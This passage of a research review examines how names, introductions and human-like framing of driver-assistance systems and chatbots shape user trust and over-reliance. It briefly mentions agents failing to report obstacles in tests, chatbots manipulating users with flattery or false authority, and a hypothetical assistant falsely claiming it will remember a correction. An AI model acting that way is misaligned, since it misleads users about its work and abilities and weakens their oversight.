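| AI only repeats its training data | Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word | They also combine what they have learned in new ways |
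| AI remembers everything about me, or nothing | Chatting does not alter the model itself | The product around it may store information separately |
| Safety training is a removable filter | Some products do have separate filters | Safety training changes the same model that holds the knowledge and skills |
| AI thinks like a human, or understands nothing | Models can do many tasks well | Doing a task well does not show that a system has beliefs or desires |

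Slogans spread some of these ideas. The phrase "stochastic parrots", for example, came from a critique of large language models that also covered their training data and the harm their text could do. According to Lin, it became a folk theory when people used it as a complete account of what the models are. Lin's paper is an essay and does not measure how many people hold each view, but the errors could plausibly lower or raise reliance. Someone who thinks a chatbot is just autocomplete may reject a correct proof, and someone who thinks it learns permanently from every correction may stop checking for a mistake they have already pointed out.

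### From silent feeds to talking assistants

Some lessons from thermostats and social media feeds should apply to chatbots. People can hold on to a wrong theory of a system if it works in everyday cases, and they may use the system for years without learning how it works. Other findings will carry over less directly. For example, many Facebook users did not know that the algorithm existed, whereas people who open a chatbot usually know they are dealing with AI.

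*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) tested when people can predict a system they cannot see inside. In the study, 1,250 people saw political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, with no explanation of the ranking, and predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would put higher. People predicted even complex algorithms well when the ranking followed a single familiar idea and the algorithm applied that idea as they would. When any of these conditions failed, they did little better than guessing, even if the algorithm only counted certain words. The study tested feed rankings, and a chatbot does far more kinds of work than a feed.

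If the same holds for chatbots, a familiar label will help users only when the assistant behaves as the label suggests. For example, a human expert who can explain a difficult theorem can usually also count the words in a paragraph. Users who see a chatbot described as an "expert" may expect the same of it and trust it on tasks it does badly.

The biggest difference is that chatbots can describe themselves. Facebook users had to infer the filter from missing posts, but a chatbot user can ask how the system works. The reply may be wrong, since the model generates it in much the same way as any other answer. Suppose a user corrects Marlow, the invented assistant, and it replies, "Thanks, I'll remember that." Unless Marlow's makers have given it a way to store the correction, it won't have access to it in the next conversation, and its reply will have given the user a false belief about its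 memory.

What a chatbot says about its failures may also affect whether people return. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates. An apology from ChatGPT was a better predictor of a student returning the following week than any type of task. When ChatGPT stated a limitation and declined to try, students' later use fell at least as much as it did after outright errors. Apologies may not be what brought students back, since those who complain and receive one may be more persistent to begin with. Students may also have returned without trusting the answers. But a user could easily take an apology to mean that the assistant has understood its mistake and will not repeat it.

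Users also interpret the same behaviour differently depending on what they already believe. Ammari and colleagues cite research in which people with a computing background, or long experience of language models, treated a nonsensical answer as an error, while novices thought the model had acted of its own accord and some became afraid of AI in general.

In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 people compared neutral chatbot replies with manipulative ones. They readily noticed some tactics, such as a false claim of authority, but often accepted flattery and excessive politeness as normal chatbot behaviour. The researchers argue that a chatbot shapes users' trust turn by turn, whereas a conventional interface stays fixed. A plain landing page that presents Marlow as a tool may therefore have little effect if Marlow acts like a friend for the first ten messages.

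## What do studies of driver assistance show about names and introductions?

Studies of driver assistance make it easier to isolate the effect of an introduction. Researchers can describe the same system differently to two groups of drivers, have both groups drive the same road, and record how long the drivers look away, how many seconds they need to take over, and whether they crash.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, drivers may stop watching the road under certain conditions but must take over when the system alerts them. A driver who mistakes a Level 2 system for a Level 3 one may be looking at a phone when they need to steer or brake.

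### What people infer from a name

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems then on the market: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. Each driver saw two of the names, with no brand or description, and judged whether various behaviours would be safe. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about Autopilot thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought napping would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

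People made the opposite mistake about Super Cruise. At least two-thirds of those asked about it did not consider hands-free driving safe, even though Cadillac had designed the system for hands-free use. It was the only one of the five that did not warn drivers to put their hands back on the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were looking ahead.

IIHS did not tell drivers the brands, but many had presumably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so their answers may reflect news stories and Tesla's reputation as well as the name. The survey also measured what people believed to be safe, and some who approved of hands-free driving might never have tried it.

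A company's reputation can affect trust too. In *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, Kraus, Forster and colleagues introduced 519 people online to a Level 3 system from a carmaker with a below-average, average or above-average reputation. They also gave each participant a one-page report of an invented test in which the system had proved either reliable or unreliable. Both the brand and the test results affected trust. People with a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking hard, relied more on the test results than others did.

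This fits a theory of persuasion called the elaboration likelihood model, in which people who are willing and able to think about a message weigh its content, while others rely on cues such as a familiar name. If chatbot users behave the same way, a table of benchmark scores will affect some readers of a launch post more than others. But the experiment shows only a change in trust, because participants did not drive.

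### One Cadillac, two introductions

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) tested whether such beliefs affect driving. They had 90 people who had never used a Level 2 system drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, after covering the car's logos and giving the system one of two invented names. Half the participants learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed what it could do and how much work it saved. Participants received this introduction as a booklet, a video or a demonstration on the road.

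Both versions contained the same safety information and no false statements, but they differed in emphasis and tone. In the AutonoDrive booklet, a smiling driver sat with her hands behind her head, while the DriveAssist driver kept hers in her lap near the wheel. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic until he reached the limitations, which he read quickly and flatly.

Afterwards, 88 of the 90 participants correctly said that they had to pay attention and be ready to take over at all times. But they disagreed about what the car could do. Singer and Jenness described eight situations that could end in a collision, such as a deer walking towards the lane, and asked whether the system would avoid a collision without help. The AutonoDrive group was more confident that it would in all eight, although the real system probably would not have done enough in most of them. This group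 was also more willing to eat or hold a phone while using the system.

Participants then drove about 31 miles on a quiet motorway with a researcher in the passenger seat. The researchers sampled four two-minute stretches of video to see where the drivers kept their hands and feet.

| | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Hands away from the wheel, first sample | 81% of the time | 61% |
| Hands away from the wheel, all four samples | 88% of the time | 77% |
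| Feet away from the pedals, all four samples | 70% of the time | 54% |
| Correctly said after the drive that the system does not respond to vehicles beside the car | 44% of people | 84% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 42% of people | 11% |

The introduction therefore affected behaviour as well as belief. But Cadillac allows hands-free driving with Super Cruise, so the extra hands-free time shows more reliance, not necessarily over-reliance. Both groups used the system for about the same share of the drive, 92% to 93%, though the researchers had asked everyone to use it as much as they comfortably could.

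A better test of over-reliance came near the end of the mapped road, where the system handed back control without advance notice. Singer and Jenness had decided beforehand to treat four seconds as the limit for a safe response. The two groups did not differ reliably by that standard, since chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in five. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), in a summary under the same title, emphasized that AutonoDrive drivers were more likely to take more than five seconds to respond (23% against 6%). That difference might be real, but the event was a poor test of it because the researcher told slow drivers to take the wheel. This cut the longest delays short, and some drivers may have been waiting for the researcher to speak.

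The drive did not correct the AutonoDrive group's overconfidence. That group's answers to the eight collision questions did not change significantly. The two groups differed on all eight questions before the drive and on only three afterwards, because the DriveAssist group had become more confident on five of the questions. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight bend rose from 27% to 62%.

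The drivers' behaviour changed in a similar way. The gap in hands-free time between the two groups was 20 percentage points in the first sample, but the published averages imply a gap of only about 8 points across the other three. Drivers in both groups took their hands off the wheel more as the trip went on, but the increase was larger in the DriveAssist group.

Singer and Jenness suggest that a pleasant drive improved people's general impression of the system because they met few situations that could have proved them wrong. By contrast, Beggiato and Krems followed drivers through three simulator trips over six weeks and found that their beliefs became more accurate. A good first experience can apparently weaken the effect of a cautious introduction if nothing goes wrong.

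Singer and Jenness also raise the possibility that branding influences people who recognize it as misleading, because the AutonoDrive group overestimated the system even though 42% of its members thought the name oversold it. But this result is for the group as a whole, and the members who thought the name oversold the system may have been the ones who judged it correctly.

The experiment cannot show how much the name contributed, because the researchers changed the name, pictures, wording and tone together. No second study has confirmed the result. *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (Singer, Tefft and colleagues, 2024) is a journal article about the same 90 drivers, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

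### From trust to collisions

Moritz Körber, Eva Baseler and Klaus Bengler measured what happened when drivers had to act to avoid a crash. In *Introduction Matters* (2018), they put 40 people through a 17-minute motorway drive in a simulated Level 3 car. One group received an introduction meant to raise trust, and the other received one meant to lower it. The drive included three traffic situations, and between them the drivers could turn to another task while the researchers recorded where they looked. Drivers could choose whether to take over in the first and third situations, but in the second they would hit an obstacle if they did not.

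The group with the trust-promoting introduction reported more trust, a medium-sized difference, and spent less time looking at the road and instruments. In the dangerous situation, these drivers took control an average of 1,154 milliseconds later, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 38 metres. At their closest approach to the obstacle, they were also 933 milliseconds of travel time closer to hitting it. Six of them crashed, while nobody in the other group did.

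Six of the 20 drivers in one group crashed, and none of the 20 in the other did. If the same six people would have crashed regardless of the introduction, the chance of all six landing in the same group would be about one in 50. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but with groups this small, the study gives only a rough idea of how large the effect is.

The introductions differed in more than wording. FAAC, which makes driving simulators, quotes the experiment's method in its article *Driver Research*. The trust-lowering text described a take-over as possible at any time, while the trust-promoting text called it unlikely but possible. The trust-lowering video had an extra scene in which a driver took over. All participants then went on a practice drive of about two minutes, during which the car prompted them to take control. The trust-promoted group had a clear road, while the trust-lowered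 group had to avoid a broken-down vehicle.

That second group had therefore practised something close to the emergency in the test. They may have reacted faster because of that practice, because they trusted the car less, or both. The result is good evidence that an introduction that demonstrates failure can affect safety. It is weaker evidence about introductions that use only words, which is how most people are introduced to a chatbot.

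Accounts of the experiment conflict on which group took control from the car more often. According to the paper's abstract, the trust-promoted drivers were more likely to overrule the car in the two situations where they had a choice, with odds 3.65 to 5 times higher. That would be strange, since they trusted the car more and watched the road less. Singer and Jenness describe the opposite result, with the trust-promoted group less likely to intervene when the car's driving looked questionable. Realtime Technologies' *Human Factors Research* (2019), an article by another simulator maker, also reports that the trust-lowered group took control 2.5 times as often.

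The abstract probably reverses the two groups. The different numbers could describe the same data. For example, if 10 of 20 drivers in one group took over and 4 of 20 in the other did, the first group took over 2.5 times as often, and its odds of taking over were four times as high.

*Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system* (2019), a correlational study, supports the link between trust and slow reactions. Drivers who collided in a dangerous event had reported more trust than those who did not, and they generally braked later, though the comparison of braking times excluded one of the colliding drivers.

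Drivers may also change what they say about a system sooner than how they use it. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) led 42 people to trust a system too much or too little, then showed them 30 videos of take-over situations in which the system was right 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. In both groups, the trust people reported soon followed the system's accuracy, but the behavioural measure of trust still depended on whether they had started with too much or too little. The participants were watching videos, so a wrong decision could not hurt them. If the result holds outside the laboratory, a questionnaire could miss the effect a bad introduction still has on what people do.

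### The Autopilot ruling

California's dispute with Tesla was over a name that millions of people had already heard. From May 2021, Tesla advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" with a statement that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat," although the cars could not drive themselves.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought a case against Tesla. An administrative law judge proposed suspending the company's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025, the department agreed that both terms were misleading and broke state law, but it reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot"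 before the dealer suspension took effect.

In February 2026, the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)."

The ruling established that Tesla's wording was misleading under California law, but not how many drivers believed it, paid less attention because of it, or crashed as a result. The DMV also said that false claims about what vehicles can do "endanger lives." That is plausible given the experiments, but the DMV's announcements contain no estimate of the harm.

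Individual crashes cannot provide that estimate either. IIHS describes three fatal crashes in which Autopilot was on and the car detected no hands on the wheel. The drivers may have taken the name literally, and may also have grown used to a system that had worked well on earlier trips, as the DriveAssist drivers did within half an hour.

Comparing crash rates before and after the change would not isolate the effect of the new wording, because Tesla changed the product at about the same time. According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), the company discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada in January, which steered owners towards the paid supervised system. If crashes fell, the cause could be the new wording, the different software or a change in who was using it.

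### How far this applies to chatbots

The findings about what drivers believed probably apply best to AI assistants. Drivers who read accurate information still overestimated a system when the name, pictures and tone emphasized its strengths. A launch post can have the same imbalance, as xAI's announcement of Grok did. Nearly all the AutonoDrive drivers knew they had to stay alert, yet many expected too much of the car. Similarly, chatbot users may know they should check important answers and still misjudge which answers are likely to be wrong.

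The name AutonoDrive resembles what this report calls an expert framing, and DriveAssist resembles a tool framing. None of these experiments tested a playful or companion framing, so they don't show how drivers would respond to a car that jokes with them or says it missed them.

The behavioural findings are harder to apply to chatbots. A driver relies on the car continuously and may have only a few seconds to notice a problem, so a late glance at the road can cause a crash. Someone reading a chatbot's answer can stop, reread it and look something up. They also see the answer before deciding whether to use it, and its content may influence them more than anything on the landing page. These differences could make introductions matter less for chatbots than for cars.

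Physical danger gives drivers a reason to be careful. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found that people in a simulator of Level 3 automated driving trusted the system less, watched it more and took over more often on a high-risk drive than on a low-risk one. The high-risk drive always came second, so practice may explain part of the difference. Someone asking a chatbot about a tax rule is in no physical danger and may not feel any need to check the answer, even if a mistake would be expensive.

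A chatbot's errors are also easier to miss than a car's. A Level 3 car sounds an alarm when the driver must take over, and a driver who ignores it soon sees the consequences. A chatbot gives no such signal when it invents a book title, and many users will never discover the mistake. Their experience is then like the quiet drive in the Cadillac, after which even the people given the cautious introduction expected too much. Experience may therefore correct a misleading introduction more slowly for chatbots than for cars.

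The drivers in the Cadillac study were also new to this kind of system, while many people who read a launch post now have used chatbots for years. That experience may influence them more than a new name does, at least on familiar tasks.

Delegating a long task to an AI agent resembles driving with automation more than asking a chatbot a question does. The user hands over control, turns to something else and depends on the agent to report when it is stuck. An agent that fails to mention an obstacle, as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models sometimes did in tests, is roughly like a car that fails to prompt its driver to take over. The drivers in Körber's trust-promoted group looked at the road less and reacted later, even though the car prompted them to take over. Similarly, a user whose introduction to an agent stressed its good judgment might check on it less often and take longer to discover an obstacle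 it did not report.

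## Does presenting a chatbot as an expert make people rely on it more?

Morabito and colleagues ran the closest chatbot equivalent of the Cadillac study. They had 162 people in the US each work with one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first read a landing page that gave a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, and compared it with others from the same company. For a third of them, the page described the model they were going to use. For another third it described a better model, overselling theirs, and for the rest it described a worse one, underselling theirs.

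This is a mild form of expert framing, because the pages made claims about the model's performance but did not state that it had the answers.

### One model, three descriptions

Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average and the undersold group at 4.79. Most of this gap came from underselling. People who read an accurate description gave an average rating of 5.33, and the difference between them and the oversold group could easily be chance. Ratings of usefulness and ease of use followed the same order, with a smaller gap.

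Participants then did three tasks with the model. They tried to reproduce a picture using an image generator, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases from sets of letters (one person turned CRTW into "Cats Request Tuna Weekends"). Afterwards the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised its own, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Morabito and colleagues report no significance test of the remaining gap, however.

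The descriptions also seemed to affect how people worked, mainly on the acronym task. Oversold participants sent more, shorter messages and tended to give orders such as "Try again." Undersold participants more often built on the model's suggestions. The study comes closest to measuring reliance when it compares the acronyms people submitted with the model's own wording. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.32 for oversold participants and 0.17 for undersold participants.

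Some of that difference could be due to the models themselves. Nobody can oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst, so two-thirds of the oversold group used a bottom-tier model and two-thirds of the undersold group used a top-tier one. But if only the model affected copying, the accurately informed group, which had an even mix of models, should have scored about 0.25, halfway between the other two. It scored 0.15, so the description probably had some effect of its own.

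Copying more did not make the results worse. GPT-5 scored everyone's final work, and the scores rose with the model's real capability but did not depend reliably on its description. The scoring was rough, because GPT-5 agreed with human raters only about as well as they agreed with one another, which was not very well. The scoring still detected differences between models, so it would probably have detected a large effect of the description, but it might have missed a small one.

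The study also lasted only one session, and the acronym task always came last, so the larger effects there could reflect either the task's open-endedness or the time people had already spent with the model. Morabito and colleagues recorded 17 measures of behaviour on each of the three tasks and did not correct for making 51 comparisons. Two or three of these would look significant by chance even if the description changed nothing. The copying result came from a separate analysis, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in a thousand.

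### Why a lower expectation can lead to a higher rating

The quality of people's work did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. Their opinion improved if they felt the model had exceeded their expectations, or if they had become more confident about working with it. The link with expectations fits expectation-disconfirmation theory from consumer research, in which satisfaction depends on how results compare with what a person expected. The link is also not very surprising, since someone who says the model exceeded their expectations is already expressing a better opinion of it.

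Suppose two people get the same decent draft from Marlow, one expecting a specialist's work and the other expecting rough notes. If the first is disappointed and the second is delighted, psychologists call the effect contrast. They call it assimilation if people see what they expect to see, so that the first person rates the draft more highly than the second does.

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the two predictions against each other. They told each participant that a travel-booking bot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. The participant then planned a trip with it by text chat. The bot was really a hired customer-service worker who did not know which description the participant had read. A separate group only read the descriptions and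 said how likely they were to try such a bot.

| Average rating out of 5 | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Interest in trying it, among people who had not used it | 1.50 | 2.95 |

Descriptions that suggested competence attracted people but led to lower ratings after use than descriptions that suggested less competence. Khadpe and colleagues think people were less forgiving when a supposedly competent bot made mistakes. However, both groups rated the bot's usability higher after use than they had expected to, so the people who expected competence may instead have been less pleasantly surprised.

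Describing a chatbot modestly may also help only in extreme cases. In a second experiment with five descriptions, people were most willing to keep using the chatbot described as a "toddler", but their willingness did not differ reliably among the other four descriptions, which ranged from "middle schooler" to "trained professional". A company might therefore gain nothing by calling its assistant a recent graduate instead of a professional.

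Khadpe and colleagues also included people who read no description of the bot. Before using it, these people expected about as much of it (2.99) as those who read a description of it as an executive or a professional. Six years later, Morabito and colleagues similarly found that overselling a model barely raised its ratings above those for an accurate description. People already seem to expect a chatbot to be competent, so a modest description has more room to lower their expectations than an expert one has to raise them.

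After people had used the chatbot, the flattering description was still an advantage in the landing-page study but had become a disadvantage in the travel study. This may be because the chatbot exceeded expectations by different amounts. A skilled adult exceeds what people expect of a toddler by much more than GPT-5 exceeds what they expect of GPT-3.5. The researchers also asked different questions. Neither study recorded whether people accepted wrong answers, so the evidence on that has to come from older systems.

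### Advice that people must accept or reject

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again, before and after seeing a machine learning model's prediction. Everyone saw the same predictions. Some people read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others read nothing about its accuracy. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies that agreed on every case in the experiment.

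People who read a figure of 90% or 95% generally switched to the model's answer more often than the rest. Those who read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who read no figure. Unlike in the chatbot studies, a strong claim raised reliance above the level without any claim, perhaps because people expect less of an unfamiliar program that judges romantic interest than of a chatbot. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

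Halfway through, Yin and colleagues told participants how well they and the model had done so far. The model had got 80% right. Before this feedback, the claimed accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched, and afterwards it explained about 1.4%. In a second experiment, the model got only 55% right in the first half. After seeing this, people who had read that it was 90% accurate behaved no differently from people who had read 60%. A third experiment compared claims of 50% and 90%, and this larger difference still affected people after they saw the same 55% result. Feedback therefore reduced the effect of the claimed accuracy but did not always remove it, and chatbot users rarely get such feedback.

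Stating a model's accuracy can increase trust even when the accuracy is low. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception with help from a model. They trusted its predictions more when told it was 50% accurate, which is no better than chance, than when given no figure. The effect nearly disappeared when the researchers also explained the percentage as a frequency, such as "right about five times in ten." But a later deception experiment, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), found that guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust. Showing an accuracy figure on a landing page may therefore increase trust only in some settings.

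Unlike a percentage, an "expert" label suggests a whole role. In 2007, Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann tested such labels by describing human and automated advisers as experts or novices. People who had only the descriptions trusted the human expert more than the automated expert, but the automated novice more than the human novice. In a second study, other participants searched images of luggage with an adviser's help. When the advisers were right only 70% of the time, reliance on the automated expert fell more than reliance on the human expert. Calling a machine an expert may therefore make its mistakes hurt its reputation more, as contrast would predict.

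Studies of expert labels need to hold the quality of the advice constant, as Yin and colleagues did. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, people who received expert advice reported much more trust than those who received novice advice. The expert advice was also better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the label's effect on trust.

### Believing that AI is helping

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments in which people solved word puzzles after being told that an AI would read their stress from a webcam and adjust the difficulty. There was no such AI. In the second experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the pretend help and 40 without it. They expected to solve about three more puzzles with the AI, and afterwards they still believed they had done better with it, but they solved 61.2%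 of the puzzles with it and 60.8% without.

People who expected a bigger benefit from the AI tended to improve more when they thought it was on. Kosch and colleagues take this as a sign that expectations might affect performance, but practice could also explain it. Someone who did the AI round second had already solved 40 puzzles, so they could reasonably expect to do better in that round and then do so.

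A year later, *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a negative description would have the opposite effect. Participants identified letters that flashed on a screen. Half read that an AI system had improved other people's performance and reduced their stress. The other half read that it had made people perform worse and was unreliable and risky. As in the earlier study, there was no actual AI system.

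Both groups expected to do better with the AI on, and both did very slightly better when they thought it was on. They responded in 604 milliseconds on average instead of 611, and got 90.1% of answers correct instead of 89.4%. For comparison, practice made people 23 milliseconds faster between the first and second halves of the experiment. Whether the text praised or criticised the AI had no detectable effect on speed or accuracy, so it mattered less than the mere mention of AI.

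This seems to conflict with the landing-page study, in which a weak description lowered people's expectations. Attention may explain some of the difference, because the landing-page participants had to pass a check on what they had read. When Kloft and colleagues repeated the negative description online with 90 people, those who had to answer every question about it correctly expected less of the AI than those who did not. This group still expected the AI to help them overall, but no longer expected to get more answers right with it. Laboratory studies with such checks may therefore overstate how much an ordinary introduction changes what people believe.

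### When more trust changes the result

A claim about accuracy changed people's final answers in the speed-dating experiments, while a flattering landing page did not change the quality of people's work. Morabito and colleagues suggest that the results differ because users do different things in each task. Someone who receives advice must accept or reject it, and that decision both reveals their trust and determines their final answer. When someone asks a chatbot to draft a letter, they get a draft whether they trust the chatbot or not.

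For example, suppose Marlow answers 100 yes-or-no questions and a user at first disagrees with 30 of its answers. The user normally switches to Marlow's answer in 9 of these cases. After reading that Marlow is an expert, they switch in 15, chosen at random. If Marlow is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements, the six extra switches gain four right answers and lose two on average, a net gain of two. If Marlow is right in only 10, they produce a net loss of two. Expert framing can therefore correct under-reliance on a model that outperforms its users and cause over-reliance on one that does worse than they do.

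The driving simulator results also fit this account, since a driver who trusts the car too much fails to reject its steering in time. The pointing experiment fits too, because the "AI-assisted" label raised people's expectations but they still did the same work by hand.

The explanation is plausible, but Morabito and colleagues offered it after seeing their results. A direct test would give people both kinds of task after the same introduction. The study's three tasks also gave users little to check. A funny acronym can't be false, and nobody had to verify the claims in the job applications. Asking a chatbot for a report with references is an open-ended task, but each reference is also advice that the user can accept or reject. If overselling the chatbot leads users to copy more of its wording, they would also copy more of its invented sources.

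### What researchers have tested on chatbots

The evidence is uneven, and the findings most relevant to over-reliance come from systems that were not chatbots.

| Claim about presenting a system as more capable | What people were using | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It raises expectations before use | GPT and Claude models; a person posing as a bot | Supported, mostly because low descriptions reduce expectations |
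| It makes people copy more of the output | GPT and Claude models | Supported on one task in one study |
| It improves or worsens the finished work | GPT and Claude models | No reliable effect |
| It makes people accept advice more often | A program predicting speed dates | Supported, more weakly after feedback |
| It makes mistakes more damaging to trust | An automated aid for luggage screening | Some support |
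| It makes people accept more of a chatbot's wrong answers | None of these systems | Untested in these experiments |

Even the chatbot evidence is ageing. The newest model in the landing-page study was GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. The effect of the description did not depend on how often people used chatbots, which is some reason to think it will last as chatbots become more familiar. But a landing page that says GPT-5 is better than GPT-4 makes a much weaker claim than an announcement that promises PhD-level expertise in any subject.

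The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could introduce the same chatbot to one group as an expert and to another as a tool, give both groups the same mix of right and wrong answers, and let them check any answer they liked. They could count how many wrong answers each group accepted, how many right ones it rejected, and how often people opened a source before deciding.

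## Do human-like or companion introductions raise trust?

A similar experiment already exists for companion framing. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people short videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. In a follow-up, they also gave people a chatbot's answers to accept or reject. Their results bear on a common argument about human-like AI, which has three steps:

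- A human-like presentation leads people to anthropomorphise a chatbot, attributing traits such as feelings, intentions or understanding to it.
- People who anthropomorphise a chatbot trust it more.
- People who trust it more accept more of its wrong answers.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, point out that companies and ethicists both tend to assume that human-like AI will increase engagement and trust, an effect companies hope for and ethicists fear.

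*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) separates anthropomorphism by description (the words people use about a system) from anthropomorphism by design (how the system itself looks and talks). A name or profile picture belongs partly to each, since users see it both before the first answer and throughout the conversation. Launch framing is mostly description, but many of the experiments in this area changed the design, so their results apply to launch announcements only indirectly.

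### Seeming human

In November 2024, Chen and colleagues recruited 470 American adults with no specialist knowledge of AI. About a quarter watched no video, and the rest watched one of three videos, each up to five minutes long. The videos shared a narrator, an introduction and an explanation of how language models learn from data. They differed in one part, which explained either how a model produces text (machine), which jobs it suits (tool) or how it could be a social partner with intentions (companion). Participants then rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

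| Average rating out of 7 | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering and reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, including intentions and self-awareness | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Bodily | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised ratings even when the researchers excluded the five capacities it had mentioned, so viewers were drawing their own conclusions. But 2.15 out of 7 is still near the bottom of the scale, so most viewers probably did not come away believing that chatbots have feelings. The effect appeared again in August 2025 with 604 new participants.

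A chatbot's design has a similar effect. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 2,400 people in six countries chat with one of four versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The most human-like version had a human emoji and a local name (Alex in English), varied the speed of its replies, wrote informally and showed warmth. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. On a five-point scale, people rated the most human-like version 0.39 points more human-like than the least. The difference was clear in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan.

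A name may do very little to make an assistant seem human. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,256 people that varied three features of a simulated financial adviser. A human-like way of writing made the adviser seem 0.29 points more human on a seven-point scale, and a photograph of a person added about 0.20. Calling it "David" instead of giving it a code number added 0.01.

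People also notice how a chatbot converses more than signs of an inner life. In a separate survey of 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked what had made a chatbot seem human or not. About a third mentioned how the conversation flowed, a quarter mentioned whether it understood their point of view, and 22.5% mentioned its speed. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness, yet 75% rated the same chatbot as at least somewhat conscious when asked directly in a questionnaire. Questionnaires may therefore exaggerate anthropomorphism by introducing ideas that people would not have raised themselves.

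### From human-likeness to trust

The next step of the argument has much weaker support. Chen and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the output of language models. The average rating was highest among those who had watched the tool video (4.77 out of 7) and lowest among those who had watched the companion video (4.31). The machine group and the group without a video fell in between, so the tool video may have raised trust, the companion video may have lowered it, or both. The tool video told people which jobs language models do well, which is a reason to trust them with those jobs, while hearing that a chatbot could be a friend is no reason to believe its factual claims.

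Inie and colleagues tested human-like wording in product descriptions. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two tutoring apps, and wrote two short descriptions of each product. One used human-like language, such as saying that the system "knows" or "decides" something, and the other avoided it. For each pair, 954 people chose between one product described in human-like language and the other described without it. When people chose the product they would trust for their own use, they picked the one with the human-like description 51% of the time, about what chance would produce.

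Preferences varied by product. For the two personal assistants, the products most like Marlow, 56% chose the human-like description, which is unlikely to be due to chance even with eight pairs compared. For the two legal advisers, people preferred the human-like description of one and the plain description of the other. Some participants wrote that they distrusted both products in a pair and had picked the one that could do less damage. The experiment is also a weak test of companion framing, because saying that software "decides" is much milder than saying it missed you.

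The clearest result on design comes from a game in which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues let participants entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, with real rewards at stake. People who had talked to the most human-like version entrusted almost exactly as much as those who had talked to the least human-like one, and the experiment was large enough to rule out more than a small difference. People wrote more to the human-like version but did not think it was more intelligent or competent, which may be why they did not trust it more. However, the game measures whether people expect a chatbot to treat them fairly, and someone could expect that while doubting the accuracy of what it says.

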